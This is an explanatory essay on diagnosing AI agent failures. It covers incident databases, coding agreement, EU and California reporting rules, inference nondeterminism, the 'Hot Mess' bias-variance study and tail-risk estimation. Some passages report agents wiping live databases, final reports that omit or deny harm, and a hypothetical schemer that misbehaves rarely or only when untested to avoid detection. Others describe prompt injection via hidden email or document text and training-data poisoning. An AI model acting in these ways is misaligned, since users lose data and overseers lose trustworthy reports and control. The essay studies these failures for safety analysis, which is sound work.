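"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding didn't catch the malicious input or the harmful output. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. These two errors call for different training, but it isn't clear from Microsoft's public advisories which one occurred.

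The four causes fall in different parts of this framework. A specification gap can be feedback that rewards the wrong goal, an incomplete system prompt, or a vague request from the user. Adversarial induction can come from poisoned training data, which is a system factor, or from a malicious web page, which is a contextual factor. A learned disposition does not fit in a single stage, because system factors produce it and cognitive errors reveal it.

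The decoding accident is the hardest failure to place. A bug in the scaffolding counts as a system factor, but a single unlucky sample from a well-trained model would appear as an error of action execution with no earlier factor to explain it. An analyst who expects every error to have earlier causes may blame whichever factor looks most plausible. Ezell and colleagues sensibly present their framework only as a way to generate hypotheses. They don't report testing whether two analysts would choose the same factors, so we don't know whether the framework would do better on this than HFACS, the aviation scheme that partly inspired it.

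### Whether the four causes compete

If an assistant's failure has a chain of causes, asking which of the four was responsible may be a mistake. Suppose a model has learned to delete too much because it was rewarded for freeing disk space. An attacker notices this and hides a line in a document saying that the neighbouring folder is full of old files that waste space. The invented percentages below show how often the assistant deletes Invoices with and without the faulty reward and the hidden line.

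| | No hidden line | Hidden line |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a corrected reward | 0% | 2% |
| Model trained on the faulty reward | 3% | 60% |

Removing the hidden line lowers the rate from 60% to 3%, and correcting the reward lowers it from 60% to 2%. These falls of 57 and 58 percentage points add up to 115, almost twice the original rate, because most of the failures required both the attack in the hidden line and the disposition linked to the uncorrected reward. The two falls therefore can't be treated as shares of the blame that sum to the whole.

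The faulty reward produced the disposition, which then contributed to the failure, so an engineer who removed the disposition by further training would get about the same result as one who had corrected the reward at the start. The attack also contributed to the failure, but it arose independently of the reward and the disposition.

An attack can also take place during training. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Researchers poisoned the training data at a rate of 8%, which changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients. The attacker didn't have to do anything after training, because the model had a learned disposition like any other. Someone who examined only the run in which it recommended a dangerous dose would find no sign of an attack.

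Three of the four causes can easily contribute to the same failure, but a decoding accident is more of an alternative to them. If a server fault put the path to Invoices into the command, the model's habits didn't cause that deletion, even if it had bad ones. Evidence for a server fault therefore counts against the other three causes.

Experiments on real incidents support this picture. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to collect 253 public reports of agent incidents and build 108 offline replications. Each replication contains the hazard that the report blames. Nearly all of them also have a control, which is meant to differ only in lacking the hazard. For a model M, they define the hazard's effect as

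τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves. One report concerned a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and it blamed a database that development work shared with the live site. When the replication included the shared database, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions with a temporary database, they never did. Over all the replications, five models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

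This is good evidence that the shared database mattered, but not that it was the only cause. When Wang and colleagues ran the same replication in two finished products, Codex and Claude Code, both asked for permission first, and neither did harm in three runs. The deletion required an agent that would go ahead without asking, as well as a database it could reach.

They also examined 208 harmful sessions. They cut each session off at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one edit at a time. An edit might remove an attacker's text, remove the request for the step, or add a warning. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, two or more different edits did. A coder who had to pick one cause for each of those 62 sessions would have to discard another that passed the same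 test.

The task's request or pressure was a cause in 63 sessions, and an attacker's text was a cause in 13. In another 42, the model took the harmful step at least 80% of the time and no edit halved the harm, not even adding a warning immediately before the step. These sessions look most like learned dispositions. Another 14 were "rare slips", in which the harmful step seldom recurred. These most resemble decoding accidents, but some may be weak dispositions, because a model with a 30% tendency to take the harmful step would meet the researchers' standard for a rare slip more than a quarter of the time. The remaining 34 sessions fit none of these groups.

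The edits changed only what the model read, so they can show that a request or a warning mattered, but not which reward or training data produced the tendency to take the step. Finding the reward or data responsible would require retraining the model.

### How incident databases assign causes

Most public databases are based on much less evidence. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports of harm and near harm. The AIAAIC repository also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. In June 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records and AIAAIC held 2,249, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents. The study found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six were in both. The causes a researcher finds may therefore depend on which database they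 search.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) was an early attempt to add technical causes to the AI Incident Database. Annotators using its Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme label what the system was for, then how it probably worked, then what probably went wrong. The causes include "concept drift" and "distributional bias". Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning.

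The first round covered 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. Specialists gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes, which suggests they seldom thought one cause was enough. About 51% of the labels were only "potential", but that figure includes the labels for goals, which Pittaras and McGregor say people nearly always know. If all the goal labels were "known", about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were "potential". The share may have been higher for causes alone.

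The method can also become circular. When the reports don't mention a cause, annotators infer one from the causes assigned to earlier incidents involving similar systems. This is reasonable, because translation systems, for example, probably do fail in similar ways. But a guess about the first translation failure becomes evidence about the second, and after several rounds the database may show a pattern that comes partly from the annotators' guesses. The "potential" marker limits this problem only if people who use the data keep it.

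Coverage has grown slowly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels by 2024. Sidhu and colleagues reported in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of it. GMF covers only technical failures, so it excludes many incidents by design. For example, when someone uses a working image generator to make a harmful deepfake, there is no technical failure to label.

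Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, describe several difficulties that more staff wouldn't solve. The first is deciding what counts as one incident. When the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, the harm went on for years, and it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. A popular chatbot can fail thousands of people in the same way, so the editors have proposed recording these repeats as "variants" of a known incident. The definition of an incident matters for recording causes because a long-running incident may involve several versions of a system, each with its own faults.

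A second difficulty is missing information. Editors can't get some facts because companies keep them private. Nobody can get others, because a device never logged them or someone destroyed the log. Paeth and colleagues place causation partly in this second group, because often nobody can check whether the harm would have happened without the system. They recommend recording the uncertainty openly, as GMF does, and point out that aviation and cybersecurity investigators manage with uncertainty too.

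Editors also need a rule for doubtful cases, and the rule affects the totals in each category. Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, because outsiders seldom know what developers and deployers were thinking. This is fair to the companies, but it puts cases of reckless disregard in the unintentional half of the CSET scheme. Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum and that several mechanisms can operate at once.

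Newer catalogues concentrate on agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events and distinguishes cases where the agent acted, where it was the target of an attack, and where a person acted on its output. It marks the agent's role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter, although the role is much simpler to judge than the root cause.

The mix of causes in a catalogue depends heavily on how incidents become public. Wang and colleagues narrowed their reports to 199 incidents that they could confirm and, in principle, replicate. Of these, 109 (55%) involved an adversary. But 89 of the 199 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and all but one of those involved an adversary. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in ordinary use, only 10 involved one. A regulator who relied on the full catalogue would conclude that attacks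 cause most agent failures, while the harmful incidents suggest that most failures happen without an attacker.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations made up 285 of their 487 records but only 5 of the 184 cases of actual harm. They warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail, since it doesn't record how many agents ran without trouble. Air traffic investigators had the same problem when they studied only errors.

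### Agreement on the causes of AI failures

Few of these projects have tested whether independent coders choose the same cause. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check every record, but they rightly don't report an agreement figure, because that person could see the existing labels. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced but didn't eliminate the differences between CSET annotators.

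Wang and colleagues used two AI models from different companies as coders. Across the six things they labelled, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.65, for whether an agent's decision had caused the harm, to 0.88, for the adversary. Their labels differed on at least one of the six in 134 of the 253 incidents, and a third model settled those cases. The third model later relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the existing labels. It assigned the same root cause to 55 of them, a kappa of 0.70. Some of the existing labels may have come from the third model itself, so agreement with a new coder could be lower.

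The rule for choosing a label also affects what the figures mean. When a report gave several causes, Wang and colleagues recorded the one nearest to the agent's decision, so an agent that deleted the wrong database goes under "wrong target" even if its instructions were unclear. This makes coding more consistent but hides specification gaps. A "wrong target" could also come from a decoding accident or a learned disposition. The researchers excluded incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure, so a catalogue built this way can't show how common server faults are.

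Agreement seems to get worse when coders go beyond the main cause. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in companies, includes a study of 62 incidents. Each incident has one primary code for the layer at which the failure arose, such as a single agent's design or human oversight. Coders could also add secondary codes, but on average only about a sixth of the secondary codes that either coder gave an incident were given by both (a mean overlap of 0.173). This is a serious weakness if most failures have several causes.

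Coders can also reach high agreement by labelling the wrong thing. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which concerns faulty measurement of AI systems, the author and an outside engineer independently gave 20 incidents identical labels. Both filed two incidents of invented legal advice or citations under legal liability, which was the consequence, although the mechanism was a model making things up. A developer who wanted to prevent such cases would look in the wrong category.

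The highest agreement figures come from raters with detailed records and concrete categories. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters classified 30 errors made by language models judging other agents' work. They had the task, the correct outcome, a full record of the agent's steps and the judges' reasoning, and they agreed on 29 of the 30 errors (kappa 0.957). The study attributes this agreement to categories defined by observable behaviour. Such categories may also be easier to apply because they don't identify the underlying cause.

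*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 incidents into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) and operations. A second labelling of 31 incidents agreed closely with the first (kappa = 0.89). Engineers with a company's internal records can therefore quite reliably classify the kind of software or hardware fault that might produce a decoding accident. But none of the four groups covers what a model has learned, so the study doesn't test whether engineers could tell a server fault from a learned disposition.

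*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. Its two coders also reached a high kappa, 0.84, but that figure needs more caution because they reached it only after rounds of reconciling their differences. Every incident also came with a documented root cause analysis, so the coders were sorting causes that someone else had found.

Even a reliable label may not predict much, because replications of incidents with the same label can have very different results. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, differences between root-cause categories explained 18% of the variation in how often models did harm, while differences between individual replications explained 75%.

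### The records that each cause requires

Ezell and colleagues set out which records an investigator needs for each group of factors. Applied to the four causes, their advice comes to roughly this:

| Suspected cause | Most useful records | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accident | Temperature, random seed, exact model version, logs from the surrounding software | Developer or the company running the service |
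| Learned disposition | Reasoning traces, notes on changes in training, access to the same model version | Developer |
| Specification gap | User's request, system prompt, details of the feedback used in training | User, deployer and developer |
| Adversarial induction | Every page, email and tool description the model read, and the sources of its training data | User, deployer and developer |

Their list omits the probability the model gave to each token it sampled, which would show an investigator whether the path to the failure had a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Without that record, the investigator has to estimate the chance by running the same model version many times, and the developer may have withdrawn that version.

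Wang and colleagues found that public reports rarely give the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. In 51 of the 108 replications, the five main models did no harm at first. Eleven of these needed a product detail that the report had omitted, such as whether the interface automatically displayed images in the agent's replies. Twelve never produced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led up to it. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that a report is wrong.

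An agent's own account is a poor substitute for logs. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49. News reports can also blame AI for harm it didn't cause. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

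Useful logs also contain private information, and companies delete them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements to keep nothing. A user who noticed the loss of Invoices six weeks later might find the evidence deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has risky powers, such as access to a user's payment accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem.

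### What EU rules require on root causes

Regulators can demand records that database editors want but have no power to require. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, and for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The second duty matters more for assistants because it applies to the developers of the most capable models.

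The Act requires these developers to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires each report to include a root cause analysis. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

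The initial report doesn't include the root cause analysis. Developers have to report what they know at that stage and record what is missing, which should reduce the pressure to name a cause too early. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Such an analysis could include all four causes. Inputs would cover a hidden command or a bad instruction, and "factors" could cover a faulty reward or a server error. But the published wording doesn't require developers to choose from a common list of causes, or to rerun the model to show that a factor made a difference. Two companies could describe the same kind of failure as "overeagerness" and "a path-handling error", and both would have given a root cause. To compare the two descriptions, the Commission would have to ask for the underlying evidence.

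For high-risk systems, the reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's form initially requires little information about causes, mainly what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive answers to a final report. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

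The OECD's proposed reporting form collects more information at the start. Reporters say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as human error and intentional misuse, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. This format suits failures with several causes and makes reports easier to compare. But it also encourages people to tick a cause before anyone has investigated, as air traffic investigators did with their checklists.

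The EU reporting duties are triggered by harm, so many assistant failures will never produce a report. The definition of a serious incident covers roughly the same kinds of harm as the OECD's definition, but harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment has to be serious. The loss of one user's invoices would probably not qualify. Near misses don't require a report either, although they can reveal the same disposition before it causes harm.

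California's frontier model law, SB 53, requires a report when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. The law excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. A company therefore has to partly diagnose the failure before it knows whether it must report it.

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). By mid-October the rules faced their first enforcement test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In one incident that year, OpenAI agents undergoing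 a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

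## Experiments that separate random from systematic failure by repeated runs

If an assistant deleted Invoices, an investigator with access to the assistant can run it again on the same request. The deletion looks like chance if it never happens again, and systematic if it happens every time.

A handful of reruns can miss a rare systematic failure. Suppose training has left the assistant with a tendency to delete invoices in 5% of runs. There is about a 60% chance that ten reruns will show no deletions, and an investigator who stopped there would probably call the original deletion a glitch. Ruling out a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 reruns without a deletion, and ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300. If the deletion does recur, that doesn't prove training caused it, because a lasting server fault would affect the reruns as well as the original run.

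### Why the same request can get different answers

At temperatures above zero, the software samples each token randomly, so runs differ. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so the same request should produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model computes its scores from an enormous number of such sums.

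Rounding alone can't explain the variation, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with a short program that repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets identical results to the last bit. The order changes because of other traffic on the server. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the processor divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same request may land in a large batch on one run and a small batch on the next. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give one user different scores, depending on who else is using the service.

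Most of these differences have no effect. But according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), a change in the last digit can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the text then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. Changing the number or version of graphics processors had similar effects.

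A failure of this kind is not necessarily a decoding accident, even though whether Invoices was deleted depended on other users' requests. Rounding can only swap tokens that the model had scored almost equally. If the swap put the path to Invoices into the command, the model had scored that path about as highly as the right one, which points to a learned disposition. But the swap may have come much earlier, between two harmless words, with the deletion following from the reasoning that came next. In that case the near-tie is not evidence about Invoices, and the investigator would have to rerun the model from several later points to find where the deletion became likely.

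Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce a run from the model version, temperature and random seed that Ezell and colleagues want them to keep. Developers can remove the problem with calculations that give the same result for any batch, and Willison notes that Thinking Machines Lab published code for this. However, exact reproduction doesn't show how likely a failure was, because with the same seed and no batch effects, even a one-in-a-million draw will recur on every rerun. To estimate that likelihood, the investigator has to rerun the same request with different seeds.

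### Splitting error into bias and variance

The best-known experiment on repeated runs grew out of a blog post in which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears about misaligned AI usually assume a system that consistently pursues one wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An AI could also be "a hot mess", with behaviour that serves no consistent goal, as is often true of people. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

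They ran each model many times on tasks with a known right answer and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is the scatter of the runs around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake on every run, and it approaches 1 if the runs scatter around the right answer.

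The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and on many subjects (MMLU), repairing real software (SWE-Bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. To check that 30 was enough, the researchers drew 100 samples per question from o3-mini. The overall averages had settled by about 30 samples, but the figures for single questions may not have. An investigator trying to explain one failure may therefore need many more than 30 runs.

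Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error-incoherence). This held for every task and every frontier model they measured. They also split runs on the same question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence. Setting a model to reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

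Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest. Bias and variance both fell with size, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. The researchers also trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

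When o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, averages of E answers had about 1/E of the variance of single answers, as statistical theory predicts, and the same bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents because they can't undo their actions. An assistant could still draft several plans and vote on them before changing any files. If it drafts five plans independently and follows the majority, a 5% tendency to delete Invoices falls to about 0.1%, which would hide the disposition, while a 60% tendency rises to 68%.

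### Why a 5% tendency scores as 95% incoherent

For a single yes-or-no failure, the arithmetic is short. Let Y be 1 if the assistant deletes Invoices and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of a deletion. The right value of Y is always 0. Then:

- the mean squared error is the average of (Y − 0)², which is p
- the average of Y is also p, so the squared bias is (p − 0)² = p²
- the variance is what remains, p − p² = p(1 − p)
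- error-incoherence is p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

The score is the share of runs without the failure. The rates in this table are invented, except those that follow from the description of the cause.

| Cause of the deletion | Rate, p | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw from a well-trained model | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| Learned habit that seldom shows | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |
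| Hidden command that usually works | 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |
| Over-broad instruction that the model always follows | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Software fault that corrupts every output | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Across repeated runs, a stable tendency to misbehave in one run out of 20 looks almost the same as random error, and a software fault looks as systematic as a deliberate policy. Treating "incoherent" as "glitch" and "biased" as "misaligned" would therefore misclassify both. A fault that affected only some requests would fall between random and systematic.

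The researchers did something close to this. For SWE-Bench, they scored each software test as passed or failed and split the error using the same formula. Their main multiple-choice results use a different formula, which compares the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer, but a version based on squared error showed the same patterns.

The measure is more informative when it covers many different requests. Two assistants might each delete the wrong folder in 5% of all runs over 100 requests. If the first does so in 5% of runs on every request, its error-incoherence is 95%. If the second always does so on five requests, all involving files more than a year old, and never on the rest, its error-incoherence is 0%. In the second case, the repeated runs show which condition triggers the failure, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

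That works only if the runs repeat the same request. For the multiple-choice questions, the 30 attempts used 10 different sets of worked examples, placed before the question, with three attempts per set. A model that always failed with one set and never with the other nine would have a failure rate of 10% and an error-incoherence of 90%, even though the examples entirely determined its failures. The design suits a study of how stable models are in general, but it is less suitable for finding the cause of a particular error because it counts a systematic response to the context as variance.

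Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the specification gap, which is the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful specification gap, so their experiments did not test whether repeated runs could separate the two parts. Repeated runs generally can't, because a model that perfectly follows a bad objective and a model that has learned the wrong lesson from a good one may both fail on every run.

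### The dispute over the "hot mess"

The early conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that future AIs will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. A widely discussed forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By that definition, a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would be highly incoherent, but it could still pursue harmful goals. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would be highly coherent.

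Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but defended the measure as a way to describe the errors that remain as models improve, separately from how often they occur. If most of the remaining error is variance, a model that pursues a goal it wasn't trained for won't pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment. This is a reason to worry less about harms that would take many runs working together, but it is less reassuring about harms that a single run can cause, like deleting a production database.

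The critic also complained that the work assumes away models that behave well under observation while planning something else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently achieve an outcome that people don't want. The 5% case shows why this is too simple. A schemer that acted on its plan in every run would score as biased, but one that acted in only 5% of runs, perhaps to avoid notice, would score as 95% incoherent. If it misbehaved only when nobody was testing it, the tests would find no error to divide into bias and variance. Randomness can also serve a purpose. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and an observer who measured only the variation between hands could mistake this for confusion.

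The critic has the stronger argument on model size. The critic points out that in Gemma3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of three settings show a robust link between greater intelligence and greater error-incoherence. But one of those two is the experiment with very small models. The other is a survey from the 2023 blog post, in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The only setting that measured full-sized language models gave mixed results. The evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent.

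The critic also argued that the very small models missed their target because they couldn't reach it, not because they were inclined to go elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the difference is important for diagnosis, because ignorance, such as not knowing about Windows junctions, would also be scored as bias.

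The finding that errors are less consistent after longer reasoning has held up better, but its explanation is disputed. Hard problems make models both reason longer and err more, so difficulty alone could produce the association. Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question was meant to rule this out. Critics have replied that a short argument may plausibly reach only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can reach any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of how the question is built, whatever model was answering it. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, but the observation still stands, and someone investigating an agent that failed after hours of work should expect reruns to fail in different ways.

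Another criticism is that a single measure of variance doesn't distinguish between the mechanisms that can produce it. An assistant might delete the Invoices folder on some runs because it had lost track of an instruction from early in a long session, because it had failed to look inside the folder first, or because training had left it almost evenly balanced between thoroughness and caution. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion might prevent the failure in the first case but not the others, so telling them apart requires reruns with an edited context.

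The researchers accepted part of the criticism. In reply to the forum post, one of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had written in haste, and revised it. A later version of the abstract changes the conference version's "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and says that the method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about hidden goals. But its opening summary still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", as if a failure that varies between runs could not come from a misaligned disposition.

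### Measuring failures that seldom happen

If an assistant deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 runs, a test of 500 reruns has a 95% chance of not reproducing the failure. Such rare failures still matter in a popular product, because a one-in-a-million failure will occur about once a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single run can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them, without using any tricks to get round that training. They took one answer at a temperature of zero, then 10,000 at a temperature of 1, and had another model judge whether each was harmful.

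| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many runs, a few mistakes by the judge could distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of the requests in the last column through those errors alone. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the increase for the Llama models. Anyone searching for a rare failure in an assistant's logs faces the same problem and should check by hand at least some of the cases the automatic judge flags.

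Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for how much more often it gives each answer:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

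The sum runs over k sampled answers. For each answer x_i, h is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those 250 was 5,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original. The estimated rate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers report that they can estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples, and that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

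The method can easily miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces, because the sample may contain no example of it. It also requires access to the model's internals and to the probability of every token, which users of a commercial assistant don't usually have.

The method could still help expose server faults. The estimate depends on the probabilities that the model assigns when it runs correctly, so it leaves out errors elsewhere. If an assistant deleted Invoices in 1% of logged runs on a particular request, but the healthy model gave that deletion a probability of one in a million, token sampling could not explain the difference. Engineers would then have good reason to look for a fault in the serving software. None of these studies has tried this. The comparison would have to use exactly the same inputs, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording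 of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Because of this sensitivity, a failure can be rare in two ways. An assistant may have a small chance of failing on ordinary requests, or it may fail reliably on requests that hardly anyone makes. Rerunning one request measures only the first kind of rarity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the second by estimating how often a chosen token would get the highest score across a large range of inputs. It also proposes a way to evaluate these estimates, since underestimates hide a real danger and overestimates waste auditors' time.

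Developers would also like to predict failures on requests they haven't tested. In one experiment, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests for dangerous chemical instructions and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. It used a small set of requests to forecast how often the worst request in a much larger set would produce such answers. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether it would do so in more than half of runs. Such forecasts help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, but they don't show why the worst request works.

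### Dividing variation among models, wordings and cases

If an investigator also varies the wording of the request, the case and the model, repeated runs can show which of these the failures depend on. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in whether a model answers correctly into three parts: stable differences in difficulty between items, sensitivity to changes in the prompt, and differences between runs of the same prompt. In symbols, for an item D, a prompt P and an outcome Y, the parts are

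Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(E[Y | D, P] | D)] + E[Var(Y | D, P)]

where E stands for an average. The last term is the only one that exact reruns measure.

A cause can explain a small share of the variance and still be important, particularly when the failure is rare. In the folder case, suppose an assistant never deletes Invoices when a user writes "tidy Reports" but deletes it in 20% of runs when the user writes "clean up Reports". If the two wordings are equally common, the overall deletion rate is 10% and the variance is 0.09. The difference between the wordings contributes 0.01, and differences between runs with the same wording contribute 0.08. Wording therefore explains only 11% of the variance, yet always using "tidy Reports" would prevent every deletion.

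The shares of variation also differ widely between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of model explained about 51% of the variation in how much the models produced, repeated runs of the same model explained 34%, and prompts explained 4%. Prompts influenced quality much more than quantity. Someone who compared two prompts with one run of each could easily mistake variation between runs for an effect of the prompt.

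In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors on qualities such as integrity. Differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores on average, and 13% for integrity. The rest came from the models or from a remainder that mixes chance with real differences in how particular models score particular texts. Running each model several times on each call would have separated chance from those real differences.

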